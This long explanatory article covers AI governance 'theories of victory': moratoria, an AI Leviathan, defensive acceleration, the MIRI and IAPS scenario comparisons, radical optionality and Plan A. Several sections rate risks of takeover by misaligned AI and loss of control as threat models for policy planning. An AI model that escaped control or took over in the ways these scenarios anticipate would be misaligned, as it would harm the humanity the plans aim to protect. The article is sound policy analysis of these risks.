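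### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, introduced the term "defensive acceleration" in a 2023 essay. The idea builds on work by Bostrom and others on differential technology development, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive. For example, a government might delay research that makes it easier to engineer a dangerous virus and speed up research on vaccines. In the endgame Katzke and Bullock described, the defensive uses of transformative AI stay ahead of its offensive uses indefinitely.

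Developing technologies in a safe order would take active government involvement. Katzke and Bullock suggested large investments in defensive research, financial incentives for companies to do more of it, and bans on some offensive technologies. Without such measures, they saw little reason to expect profit-seeking companies to follow a safe order. A country with a big enough technological lead might do the work alone and share the results, but they didn't expect that to happen by default.

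If the plan requires every country to slow down offensive AI, each has the same reason to cheat as under a moratorium. It also isn't always clear whether a technology will mainly help attackers or defenders. Software that finds security flaws can help a company repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. One commenter thought that attackers always have the advantage in software security, since anyone with enough time and resources can breach any network. That is too strong as a claim about the future, but it is a reason not to assume that the defensive endgame exists.

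"Outpacing" offence may not be enough either. If defenders have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 100 independent attempts to cause a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Existential security would require defenders to stop nearly every serious attempt or make such attempts very rare. That may be why Katzke and Bullock thought defensive acceleration might work better alongside another plan, such as a moratorium, than alone.

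The table compares the three plans, using the verdicts Katzke and Bullock gave.

| Test | Moratorium | AI Leviathan | Defensive acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure endgame | Yes, as long as it succeeds | Yes, if people can build and control it well | Yes, if defence stays ahead indefinitely |
| Preserves optionality | Yes, humanity could lift it later | Doubtful, because mistakes could be permanent | Yes, no technology is off-limits for ever |
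| Plausible strategy | Yes, despite the coordination it needs | Yes, at least if technical control is solved | Yes, but challenging |
| Prescribes action | Yes | Yes, but leaves out key details | Yes, though the right technologies are often unclear |
| Robust across scenarios | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

All three pass the security test only if we assume they work as intended, so the test barely distinguishes between them. The robustness test might have distinguished between them better, but Katzke and Bullock never applied it to any of them.

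### The missing balance of power

One commenter wanted a fourth candidate, a world with a few AI powers that avoid war because they get along or because each could destroy the others. Another replied that this was far from robust, because competition would push the powers to build more capable systems, and a balance that held at one level of technology might not survive the next, perhaps only a few years later.

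Katzke and Bullock's view of nuclear deterrence supports the same conclusion, since a balance between AI powers would also depend on rational governments. However, they suggested in a footnote that governments with access to transformative AI might behave more rationally. If so, deterrence could be safer in an AI age than it has been in the nuclear age, but the paper doesn't pursue the idea.

The omission became more noticeable in 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", a version of the sabotage standoff that Barnett and Scher described. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford doubted that it would hold. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argued that watching rivals' progress, which any such standoff requires, was harder than the proposal's supporters had admitted.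 A government that misjudged its rival's progress might attack without cause or act too late.

These problems are good reasons to reject a balance of power as an endgame, but weaker reasons to leave it out of the discussion, since the world may well end up with several competing AI powers if no agreement or monopoly emerges. Under Katzke and Bullock's scheme, a planner could include a balance as a temporary step in a strategy, but the tests don't specify how safe that step must be or how long it must last.

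### Endgames that nobody wants

Katzke and Bullock relied on optionality to exclude worlds that are secure but terrible. It excludes a world in which humans are extinct and their AI "mind children" remain, because humanity would have no options left. It also counts against a tyranny that nobody can remove.

But the test doesn't specify whose options have to stay open. A small group in control of a Leviathan could keep every choice open for itself while everyone else had none. The test also covers only permanence, so a cruel government that might fall in a century could pass. Katzke and Bullock said that an endgame shouldn't lead to "an obviously undesirable future", which would presumably exclude that government. Still, each planner has to judge which futures are undesirable, and planners disagree most about the less obvious cases, such as a safe world in which one country makes all the important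 decisions.

Optionality can also conflict with security. People who can lift a moratorium when AI becomes safe can also lift it too early. If each generation has a 5 per cent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of ten generations makes it is about 40 per cent. Requiring a large majority of countries to agree to lift the moratorium would lower the risk, but it would also let a minority keep the ban in place after it had stopped being useful. Katzke and Bullock recognised this conflict in the Leviathan, where tighter human control might weaken enforcement, but it also affects their moratorium, which they credited with both security and optionality.

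### Success in every plausible scenario

The robustness test is the hardest to pass. A moratorium could come too late if transformative AI is only months away, because treaties take years. A Leviathan is extremely dangerous if nobody knows how to control it. Defensive acceleration can't produce a secure world if attackers have a lasting advantage. All three scenarios are at least plausible, so no candidate is likely to pass alone.

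Katzke and Bullock wrote that a robust theory of victory would probably be a set of conditional plans rather than a single endgame and strategy. For example, it might call for pursuing endgame A with strategy X in one scenario and endgame B with strategy Y in another. Maas's tentative preferences in 2022 had taken the same form.

The answer makes sense, but it doesn't fix the test as they worded it. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that AI is easy to control, in which case only a Leviathan works, and a 40 per cent chance that it is hard to control but arrives slowly, in which case only a moratorium works. In the remaining 20 per cent, it is hard to control and arrives quickly, and nothing works. Someone who always recognised the scenario in time and chose accordingly would succeed 80 per cent of the time, twice as often as someone who committed to either plan. Yet this conditional theory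 fails the test, because nothing works in one of the plausible scenarios. A planner would do better to estimate the total probability of the scenarios in which a theory works than to require it to work in every plausible one.

People also have to recognise which scenario they are in. If they are right only three-quarters of the time, and the wrong plan always fails, their chance of success falls to 60 per cent (0.8 × 0.75). At 50 per cent accuracy, the conditional theory is no better than committing to one plan from the start. People may also learn the important facts too late. For example, researchers might not learn how hard transformative AI is to control until somebody has nearly built it, when there is no time left to negotiate a treaty.

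Governments would have to prepare both plans in advance to keep them available, and the preparations could clash. If a country keeps an advanced AI project in reserve in case it needs a Leviathan, it may frighten others out of a moratorium, just as support for a national champion can frighten them out of a joint programme. In another footnote, Katzke and Bullock wrote that people could equally well speak of a "portfolio" of theories and that the distinction wasn't important. It matters here because a portfolio means working on several plans at once, whereas a conditional plan might mean leaving some of them alone until people know more. In this example, a government might have to give up the reserve project, and with it the chance of a Leviathan, before anyone knew whether the moratorium would work.

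## How research groups used the idea to compare plans

Katzke and Bullock wanted a theory of victory to work in every plausible scenario, but they didn't test any of their three candidates that way. Six months later, they and their colleague Sammy Martin compared similar plans under different conditions. Researchers at MIRI and at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) later made their own comparisons. All three groups put less effort into describing victory than into working out what would make one plan better than another.

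### Three strategies and two unknowns

Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, examined three plans they thought were behind most research and advocacy in the field. Under Cooperative Development, governments and companies would get defensive technology ready before offensive technology, without giving any one project control of everything. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or a few allies would nationalise AI development, at least in effect, and race to build an aligned system first. Under a Global Moratorium, governments would slow or stop work above some level of capability until it was safe to continue. These plans closely resemble the defensive acceleration, AI Leviathan and moratorium plans in the earlier paper.

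Martin and his co-authors asked which plan looked best depending on how hard alignment is and how long people have before transformative AI arrives. They rated difficulty on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, the training methods of 2024 are enough to make a system do what its developers intend. Levels 4 to 7 require methods that were still experimental, such as probing a model's internal workings. Levels 8 to 10 require fundamentally new ideas, and even those might not work. They called timelines short if they were under five years and long if they were over twenty.

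| Strategy | Best conditions | Main weakness | Can people switch to another plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Development | Plenty of time, especially if alignment is easy | Defences may come too late, or a country may break away and race | Yes, fairly easily |
| Strategic Advantage | Little time, with easy or moderate alignment | Everything depends on one project, and rivals may attack it | Only with great difficulty |
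| Global Moratorium | Very hard alignment without much time, or almost no time at all | Governments may never agree to it or enforce it | Perhaps to Cooperative Development, but not to Strategic Advantage |

More time helps Cooperative Development because nearly everybody has to adopt defences such as better software security, while an attacker needs only one working weapon. If time is short but alignment is manageable, a single well-guarded project might keep dangerous systems from spreading until defences are ready. If alignment is close to impossible, nobody will control the system, no matter who builds it.

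To isolate the effects of time and difficulty, Martin and colleagues assumed that all three plans were feasible and that the reader had no prior preference among them, though they called the second assumption unrealistic. They discussed feasibility separately, ranking the plans by how easily people in AI governance could persuade governments to adopt them. Cooperative Development ranked first and the moratorium last.

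Leaving feasibility out makes the moratorium look best in some of the cases where it would be hardest to achieve. In December 2024, Martin and colleagues gave 2027 as an example of an extremely short timeline, which they thought made a moratorium more attractive even if alignment was fairly easy. That gave governments two or three years to negotiate. If transformative AI does arrive in 2027, they now have about a year at most. Martin and colleagues also warned that a failed attempt at a moratorium could be worse than not trying, because a partial slowdown might hold back the most careful developers most, which would weaken both of the other plans.

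They described the moratorium as an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it is confident the other will. Suppose a country assigns a value of 4 to both sides halting, 3 to racing alone, 2 to both racing, and 0 to halting alone. If *p* is the chance that the other side halts, halting is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Halting is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. Two governments that both prefer a halt could therefore still race, so the moratorium depends heavily on whether inspectors can verify compliance.

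Martin and colleagues also ranked their goals, which Katzke and Bullock had not done. They put avoiding extinction and permanent mass suffering first, and avoiding a lasting authoritarian order second. Their third goal was to avoid any unnecessary permanent commitment, even to good values, and their fourth was to leave room for moral and political progress. Under this ranking, a tolerable but unchangeable world government is better than extinction but still a serious failure.

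### Why they were not theories of victory

Martin and colleagues deliberately called their plans "strategies". In their view, a strategy sets out what to do now and over the next few years, while a theory of victory describes an end state and the broad path to it more abstractly. A strategy might be one way of reaching that end state.

This changed the meaning of the term. In *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, Katzke and Bullock required a theory of victory to include a strategy that prescribes action. By December, Katzke, Bullock and Martin had moved most of the prescription out of the theory, which became little more than an endgame with a sketch of how to get there.

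The division made plans easier to compare, because researchers could assess a plan before it was complete. But Martin and colleagues acknowledged that any of the three strategies could succeed without achieving existential security. For example, the report *A Narrow Path* proposed a 20-year moratorium followed by a return to development. Governments could carry out the moratorium perfectly and still have no safe way to proceed when it ended.

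### MIRI's four scenarios

When Barnett and Scher published MIRI's research agenda in May 2025, they named the Convergence study as one of the two earlier works most similar to theirs. They cited Katzke and Bullock's 2024 paper only as one of seven references under a question about which high-level plans seem promising, and did not discuss its definition or apply its tests. The citation shows that they knew of the paper, but not that it influenced them.

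Barnett and Scher compared "scenarios" because they wanted to include futures they thought likely but opposed. For each, they asked what would have to be true for it to work, what could go wrong, how people could move to a safer scenario, and what a successful end state would be. Answering the last question comes close to giving a theory of victory.

Barnett and Scher favoured a scenario in which countries first build an "Off Switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere) and later use it to impose a halt. They thought there was too little political will for a halt in 2025, so they mainly asked governments to preserve the ability to impose one. A government that doubted the risk of losing control of AI might still want that ability to protect against terrorism.

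In the US National Project scenario, the American government would use AI to automate AI research, reach superintelligence first, and use its advantage to suppress rival projects. Barnett and Scher thought the resulting system was extremely unlikely to be aligned. In the Light-Touch scenario, private companies continue developing AI with little government intervention. The remaining scenario, Threat of Sabotage, is a standoff.

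| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad permanent outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt has the lowest rating, or ties for it, in every column. A reader who accepts the table can therefore prefer the halt without deciding whether a war would be worse than a permanent tyranny. But Barnett and Scher said their ratings followed mainly from how they had described the scenarios, and they listed the difficulty of implementing a halt separately, as one of its drawbacks. A halt that one country secretly breaks might deserve a much worse rating for war than the successful halt in the table.

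Barnett and Scher's preference also depends on their view that alignment might take decades to solve, while dangerous systems could arrive in the 2020s. Martin and colleagues recommended a moratorium for roughly those conditions, so the two groups largely agree about what to do if alignment is very hard and time is short. Someone who rejects Barnett and Scher's conclusion would probably do better to ask first whether alignment is that hard, since debating the merits of treaties is unlikely to settle the matter.

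### The nine strategic visions

IAPS published the most systematic of these comparisons, *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues. It sets out nine "strategic visions", defined as high-level views of how to get safely through the transition to a world with powerful AI. Its subtitle, *Mapping Pathways to Victory*, keeps the military word "victory". The report probably came out around the beginning of 2026, because IAPS lists its publications from newest to oldest and placed the report directly below a commentary on the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026.

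The visions differ in how much and in what way governments get involved, how centralised AI development is, and how the major powers deal with one another. BlueDot's course unit *Visions of Victory*, which assigns the report, describes the nine as a map with two axes, from private to government control and from centralised to distributed development.

Plans from earlier in the debate illustrate the four combinations of government or private control with centralised or distributed development. Strategic Advantage is centralised under government control, since one state runs one project. A plan in which a single company builds an aligned system and uses it to end the acute risk period is also centralised, but private. Defensive acceleration as Buterin described it would be private and distributed among many developers. Several national projects that hold one another in check would be distributed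 but under government control. Some of the IAPS visions aim to preserve an international balance of power, which Katzke and Bullock had left out.

Delaney and colleagues gave each vision four colour ratings. Three covered the risks that most concerned them: a takeover by misaligned AI, a war caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power in its own hands. The fourth covered feasibility. Green meant low risk or high feasibility, red meant the opposite, and yellow was in between. They described all 36 ratings as subjective.

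Delaney and Wildeford, two of the four authors, had already written about mutual sabotage, and Wildeford had been sceptical of it. Other specialists might have coloured the same table differently, and those differences would be a useful starting point for debate.

The ratings include feasibility, which most definitions of a theory of victory had neglected, but colours are too coarse for some choices. Suppose a treaty-based vision leaves a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe if it works and a 40 per cent risk if governments try it and fail. If it has a 20 per cent chance of working, the total risk is 33 per cent (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 40). A company-led vision might leave a 25 per cent risk if it works and the same 40 per cent if it fails, but have an 80 per cent chance of working, for a total of 28 per cent (0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 40). The treaty is therefore the worse choice, even though it is much safer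 if it works. If its chance of working rose to 35 per cent, it would become slightly better than the company-led vision, although its feasibility might still be rated red.

There is also no separate rating for misuse by terrorists or criminals. Barnett and Scher counted such misuse among the main dangers, as did Martin and colleagues. A vision that spreads powerful systems widely could score well on concentration of power without losing points for enabling more people to make weapons with them.

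### From cruxes to policies

Delaney and colleagues connected the visions to practical decisions, starting with cruxes, the factual questions whose answers help determine which vision a person favours. Examples are how fast AI will progress and how much it will change the balance of power between countries. The person then uses that vision to decide which policy objectives to pursue.

Aird had suggested much the same method in 2023, but his diagram ran from theories of victory to particular actions. Adding the cruxes shows what might change someone's mind. For example, good evidence that AI progress will be slow would make visions that depend on long negotiations more feasible. Evidence that AI will hardly affect military power would give countries less reason to fight over it, which should lower the risk of war in visions where several countries compete.

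The chain can't explain every disagreement, because people also weigh the risks differently. Two officials might agree on every crux and still choose different visions because one fears a world war most and the other fears a permanent dictatorship, and more evidence about AI wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

### A worked audit: security and the American lead

Delaney and colleagues used the chain to look for objectives that are desirable whichever vision turns out to be right. They found that better cybersecurity at AI developers was desirable under almost all of the nine visions. Increasing the US lead over China in advanced AI looked less valuable under visions meant to preserve an international balance of power.

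Better security is mainly meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run the model. Cooperative Development relies on careful developers staying ahead of reckless ones, and a theft could quickly erase that lead. A national project has to keep its system away from rivals and terrorists. Security also helps a moratorium, because any group that steals an advanced model could secretly continue the work.

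A balance of power that depends on mutual sabotage is hard to reconcile with strong security, because the major powers must be able to see and disrupt one another's projects. An auditor could treat protection against criminals and terrorists, which helps under all of these plans, as a separate objective from protection against foreign intelligence agencies, whose value depends on the plan. Countries could also agree on other ways to observe one another's projects. Barnett and Scher cited the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed countries to fly surveillance aircraft over one another's territory.

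The value of the American lead is harder to assess. Under Strategic Advantage, the lead is the plan's main goal. Under Cooperative Development, it helps if American developers are more careful than Chinese ones, but hurts if it makes China race harder. Before a moratorium, it might give the United States something to bargain with, or it might make China refuse an agreement that would keep China in second place.

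A larger lead is most harmful where safety depends on a balance of power. In his IAPS memo on deterrence, Delaney argued that supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities between countries, not on one of them reaching a fixed level of superintelligence, so China is unlikely to lose its position as a great power if its systems remain nearly as good as America's. By that reasoning, each increase in the American lead gives China more reason to sabotage American projects or to attack before it is too late.

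The scores below are invented to show how an auditor might finish the work. They range from −10 (very harmful) to +10 (very helpful).

| Plan | Better security | Larger US lead |
|---|---|---|
| National project | +6 | +8 |
| Moratorium | +5 | 0 |
| Balance of power | −2 | −8 |

If the auditor gives the national project 40 per cent of the weight and the other two plans 30 per cent each, better security is worth +3.3 and a larger lead +0.8. If she then moves just ten percentage points from the national project to the balance of power, better security is still worth +2.5, but a larger lead becomes harmful, at −0.8. Better security would look harmful only if she put more than 70 per cent of the weight on a balance of power.

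Her answers to the cruxes can change the scores as well as the weights. If she learns that AI gives its owner little military advantage, she would expect a larger American lead to frighten China much less. Raising the score for that effect from −8 to −1 makes the lead worth +2, even with the second set of weights. For an official deciding whether to support a larger lead, research on AI's military value could therefore be more useful than another study of how to achieve one.

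However, an objective that helps under most visions may not be the best one to pursue, because it may help only a little under each. Counting visions can also mislead, because they aren't equally likely and some may be close variants of one another. If an analyst split the national project into three versions, for example, a larger American lead would seem to have three visions in its favour instead of one.

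The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, ran a related exercise in *AI Preparedness*. It identified 20 policies that Europe could adopt under five possible futures: a plateau in AI progress, a takeoff in which AI improves itself, domination by a few companies, an arms race between the United States and China, and successful diplomacy. These futures might happen to Europe, whereas the IAPS visions are plans that people can try to carry out. CFG's approach makes sense for governments that can't decide whether the United States and China will race. An American official has more reason to use the IAPS approach, since American policy will partly determine which future happens.

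### Teaching people who don't know which vision is right

BlueDot teaches the comparison through about three hours of reading. An earlier version of the unit listed the IAPS report, a shorter introduction to it, and a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that examines the assumptions behind five American governance proposals. The current version opens with an essay on "radical optionality", which BlueDot presents as a strategy for people who don't know which world they are in. Students then use the IAPS report to see where that strategy fits among the nine visions.

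Katzke and Bullock's paper is now optional reading in BlueDot's course, though BlueDot still describes it as a call for people to state their theory of victory. Students read the IAPS ratings and its section on policy objectives, but only skim the section on cruxes. That is understandable in a short course, but students who don't study the cruxes will find it hard to judge whether the ratings are right. The reading list shows what one influential course teaches, but not how its graduates later make plans.

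The essay on optionality came from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the successor to the Legal Priorities Project, where Maas had begun his series on strategic perspectives. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) proposed that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly acquire the ability to regulate well later. This is Charlie Bullock, not Katzke's co-author Justin Bullock. The essay appeared on 20 April 2026, but Harvard Law School's *Radical Optionality* (2025) had already announced a talk with that title for 30 April 2025.

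Winter and Bullock asked readers to accept four assumptions: that transformative AI might arrive within ten years; that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to manage it; that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight; and that governments need years to build the necessary institutions, so they have to start before the technology exists.

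They wanted governments to collect information from leading AI companies, test models, protect whistleblowers, hire experts and help companies protect their models from theft. They also wanted rules that regulators could update quickly. California's vetoed bill SB 1047, for example, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after legislators passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have changed the threshold much sooner than legislators, who would have needed to pass a new bill.

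These measures are not radical in themselves. The proposal is radical because Winter and Bullock would put an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital into them. They argued that even a 5 per cent chance of making the arrival of transformative AI go better would justify a measure's cost many times over. That holds if the measure has no effect the other 95 per cent of the time. But if it also has a 5 per cent chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is zero, which is the problem Muehlhauser had described in 2021. Winter and Bullock did tell governments to be wary of counterproductive measures. Political capital is also limited, so a minister who uses it all on a testing agency may have none left for a treaty.

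They argued that their approach made sense whether a reader agreed with Buterin or with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who expects the US government to take over development of transformative AI. In either case, a well-informed government with expert staff would do better than an ignorant one. This argument is persuasive for most of their list, but model security doesn't suit every vision. Protecting models from foreign governments, particularly China's, as they wanted to do, could undermine a balance of power based on mutual sabotage.

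They did not want to keep every option open either. They declined to recommend broader emergency powers because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its enemies. They gave the example of the US Department of War's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, in which they thought the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. Their caution is reasonable, but it could leave a government with fewer choices in a real emergency.

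### What "strategic vision" and "optionality" leave out

Delaney and colleagues' "strategic vision" keeps the central idea of a theory of victory, a story of how people get through safely. They added feasibility and made it easier to see which factual beliefs support each plan. Their definition does not require a lasting end state, so a vision could qualify even if it only got humanity through a dangerous decade. It also drops the requirement that one theory work in every scenario. They looked instead for individual policies that work under many visions, which is a much easier standard to meet.

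Radical optionality leaves out more of the theory of victory, since it sets out what a government should do this year but doesn't describe what success would look like. Katzke and Bullock had used "optionality" for a feature of the end state, in which later generations could still change course, while Winter and Bullock used it for the choices available to democratic governments during the transition. A government with excellent options in 2027 could still use them to build something that leaves nobody any options afterwards.

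Not having to agree on an end state is useful in politics. A senator who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and one who wants America to build it first could both vote to fund a testing agency, though they would disagree about how the government should respond to its findings. Winter and Bullock accepted that preparation might no longer be enough if transformative AI was imminent and serious dangers were appearing. They suggested rules that take effect only when specified conditions are met, but left the choice of conditions for later.

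Barnett and Scher also described their Off Switch in terms of optionality. They thought a government could lose the option to halt AI by waiting, as chips spread to secret sites and developers learned to build dangerous systems with fewer chips. Keeping that option would require governments to track chips and restrict some research well before a crisis. Winter and Bullock limited themselves to measures that cost companies almost nothing, and they opposed a treaty banning the development of the most advanced AI. Both pairs wanted to keep options open, but they disagreed about which were worth the effort of preserving, a judgment that depends on what each pair thinks could go wrong.

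## Did the term improve planning?

Katzke and Bullock argued in 2024 that one positive goal is easier to plan for than many separate dangers, and that groups that state their goals will discover where those goals conflict. Their case also requires that people can already describe plausible routes all the way to safety, and that having such a route changes planners' decisions, since the route would otherwise be useless.

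### One goal or many dangers

Katzke and Bullock supported the first claim with an analogy to chess. Beginners often fall into opening traps, and many find it easier to learn an opening system, such as the London System, than to learn each trap separately. With a system, they set up their pieces the same way each game without thinking much about the opponent's moves. Similarly, a planner might do better to work towards one safe outcome than to tackle loss of control, misuse and every other threat one by one.

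The London System is a safe shortcut because players have tried it in a huge number of games and know it leads to a sound position, whereas nobody has yet reached existential security. The paper opens with a closer comparison, a remark by the chess champion José Raúl Capablanca that players should study the endgame before everything else. But a chess endgame has few pieces, and players often know for certain who should win it, while planners in AI governance don't yet agree on which endings count as wins.

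Planners who start from a chosen outcome still need a list of dangers to judge whether that outcome is secure. If they aim for a worldwide moratorium, for example, they have to consider how a secret project, a thief or a well-armed state could break it. But they can test one arrangement against all the dangers together and notice when a remedy for one makes another worse.

A clear goal can obscure how fragile a plan is. A plan of five independent steps, each 80 per cent likely to work, succeeds only about a third of the time. The best reply to this objection is that planners can't strengthen a step until they have identified it. If each step had a fallback that worked half the time when the first attempt failed, each would be 90 per cent likely to succeed, and the whole plan 59 per cent.

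*Have we already lost?* (2026) describes a real plan with this weakness. Its writer, who had helped propose safety commitments for AI companies, recalled a three-step plan for "victory" from mid-2024. People worried about AI would first buy time, mainly by getting companies to promise to pause if their systems became dangerous. Developers would then build AI that could double or triple the speed of research but was still weak enough to control. Finally, people would use that AI to solve the remaining technical and policy problems. The writer thought the last step had received the least effort and that many people hoped to improvise it.

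The AI safety community did much of what the plan required, putting people and money into the AI company Anthropic, tests for dangerous capabilities, and methods for aligning current systems. But the second part of *Have we already lost?* said that by early 2026 the first step was failing. Other companies had made weaker commitments than Anthropic, Anthropic had loosened its own, and the US administration openly opposed "AI safety". AI was also advancing fast, which left less time for everything else. The writer did not think the cause was lost, partly because work on aligning current systems had gone better than expected.

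If people had set out the plan in 2024 and estimated the chance of each step, they might have noticed how much depended on promises that companies could withdraw. They might also have assigned more people to the last step. But this account of the plan is one person's recollection two years later, and a reader objected that the plan was that of one circle within the field.

### Total victory in animal advocacy

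Animal advocates have had a similar argument about whether an ambitious final goal helps. One argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the movement should stop describing its aim as ending factory farming and instead aim to help as many animals as possible. The advocate thought factory farming might never end, so promising its end would cause burnout and draw money towards projects that offer complete success, such as growing meat from animal cells. For example, getting McDonald's to use only cage-free eggs spares about 7 million hens a year from cages. That is a great achievement for the hens, but it looks like a tiny step towards ending factory farming because it affects only about 0.1 per cent of laying hens. After objections, the advocate narrowed the argument to hopes of ending factory farming within the next few decades.

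One reader defended the ambitious goal by arguing that a 10 per cent chance of ending all the suffering on factory farms has ten times the expected benefit of a certain 1 per cent reduction. The advocate put the chance of ending factory farming by 2060 at only 1 to 5 per cent. Even that would be worth at least as much as the certain reduction if the chance came entirely from the movement's work, but it probably doesn't, because new technology could also help to end factory farming. A funder needs to know how far extra money for ambitious projects would raise the chance. An increase from 3 per cent to 3.5 per cent would have half the expected benefit of the certain reduction.

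Another reader pointed out that ending factory farming is only a proxy for reducing suffering. A methane tax could shrink the beef industry, but total suffering could rise if people ate more chicken instead. An AI governance planner who treats a halt as victory could make a similar mistake if the halt drove dangerous work into secret laboratories.

Other advocates wanted more planning for total victory. One asked groups to publish their theories of victory and suggested paying a team of three to five researchers to identify milestones. A sceptic replied that no fixed set of milestones leads to victory, because politics and technology change too quickly. Seven years earlier, for example, researchers might have chosen the sale of cell-grown meat in major supermarkets as a milestone, but the technology turned out to be far off. The sceptic also thought earlier attempts at such planning had produced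 almost nothing useful. The advocate knew of only a couple of attempts and considered that too few to dismiss the idea.

The comparison with AI has limits. If advocates reduced animal suffering by 90 per cent, they would have achieved most of what they wanted, and one forum member asked what a theory of victory would add. Humanity can't go partly extinct, but the probability of extinction can be partly reduced. A funder who helps to reduce it from 20 to 10 per cent has done a great deal of good without knowing how humanity will deal with the remaining risk.

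### Conflicts in the open

Animal advocacy also illustrates the second claim. The campaign group Animal Rising tried to block new factory farms in the United Kingdom while other groups were trying to get more space for each farmed chicken. A forum member thought that blocking farms worked against the effort to get more space, presumably because giving the same number of birds more room requires more buildings. The member wanted one diagram to show both plans and the chance that blocking British farms would move production to countries with lower standards.

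Katzke and Bullock expected similar conflicts in AI governance. A group working on one threat might accidentally undermine work on another, and two groups might be pursuing incompatible theories of victory without realising it. They therefore asked people to make their theories explicit and, "when appropriate, public". That qualification is sensible, but it lets any group decide that its own plan should stay private. For four months, readers could see the results of the Rethink Priorities survey only on request. Two groups that write down their plans but keep them private will not discover that the plans conflict.

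Publishing Plan A allowed a reader to point out a possible weakness in it. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presented this plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040 as a recommendation, not a prediction. One reader objected that it relied too much on controlling data centres. If researchers could still share ideas freely, the reader argued, somebody might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge.

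Others replied that Plan A did include efforts to slow algorithmic progress. One of its authors worried that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked how an agreement between the United States and China could survive if both governments knew of such an algorithm, since each could run it in secret. The critic conceded that extinction would probably follow even then, and said the restrictions were mainly meant to cause delay.

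This exchange supports the second claim. The participants began by arguing about data centres and found that they disagreed about whether the leading companies' research could ever be safe enough to continue. Publishing the plan revealed this disagreement but did not resolve it, although the author was willing to consider the stricter version if governments ever had the political will. The discussion needed a detailed plan, but nobody had to call that plan a theory of victory.

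### Can anyone describe a complete route?

One commenter rejected the military approach because AI planners have no record of past failures to study. The author's reply mainly addressed the commenter's other objection, about espionage, and did not explain how planners could manage without such a record.

A long military record does not guarantee a good theory of victory either. In October 2026, Alexus Grynkewich, the American general who commands NATO's forces in Europe, said the alliance would win by blocking an attack, blunting its advance and breaking the attacking forces. Duyvesteyn (2026) objected in *A Theory of Victory?* that this did not explain how stopping an attack would lead to a political settlement, or when Russia would give up and seek peace. If NATO's theory still has this gap after centuries of warfare to study, AI planners should expect gaps in theirs.

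AI planners can, however, use evidence about individual steps. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, summarised its steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both countries could inspect. They would gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts. People would keep those systems in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment. Around 2040, once governments were confident that the systems were aligned, they would give the systems the final say over a few critical matters, such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence would come after that.

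The AI Futures Project estimated that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Other researchers can test the first figure against sales records. Alexander pointed out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years and that the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades. He concluded that the countries should try to get what they want from an AI agreement within a decade or two, before it falls apart.

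So by 2026 Plan A had described a complete route. Its plausibility is harder to judge, because it assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries behave realistically and try to thwart it when that suits them. The AI Futures Project considered the plan "plausible enough to aim for". A few months earlier, *Foundational beliefs* (2026) had argued that too many people planned around an idealised government instead of the one they had, and recommended a portfolio of strategies. That criticism applies to Plan A, although it was not written about it.

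Alexander reported a more modest defence of Plan A, that it is meant to be a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a job-retraining programme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask what it would lead to and whether the result would be as good as Plan A. A plan can serve that purpose even if it is unlikely to happen, provided nobody treats it as a forecast.

Many proposals do not describe how they would end. Barnett and Scher considered an international agreement that lets countries keep developing AI under supervision until they build superintelligence. They found it "very unclear how this ends", and thought it would work only if alignment turned out to be tractable. They also warned that companies counting on easy alignment could switch to a halt only if they moved carefully enough to notice they were wrong.

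### Have planners acted differently?

Katzke and Bullock explained how a theory of victory should affect decisions. As long as no theory was clearly best, they preferred projects that would support several, such as raising public awareness of AI risk and strengthening AI governance organisations. If there were few such projects, they thought people might do better to go "all in" on one theory or a few compatible ones.

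The first part of this advice would have changed little at Open Philanthropy, which was already funding such projects in 2021. A theory of victory should make more difference to a funder that has to abandon one plan to commit to another, but documented examples of that are hard to find.

Plan A is one possible case. It requires equipment that lets each country monitor the other's data centres, which would take one or two years to get ready. Alexander wrote that he had recently recommended grants to organisations developing it, a funding decision that matches a step in the plan. But he did not say that the plan had persuaded him, and inspectors would need similar equipment under most international agreements.

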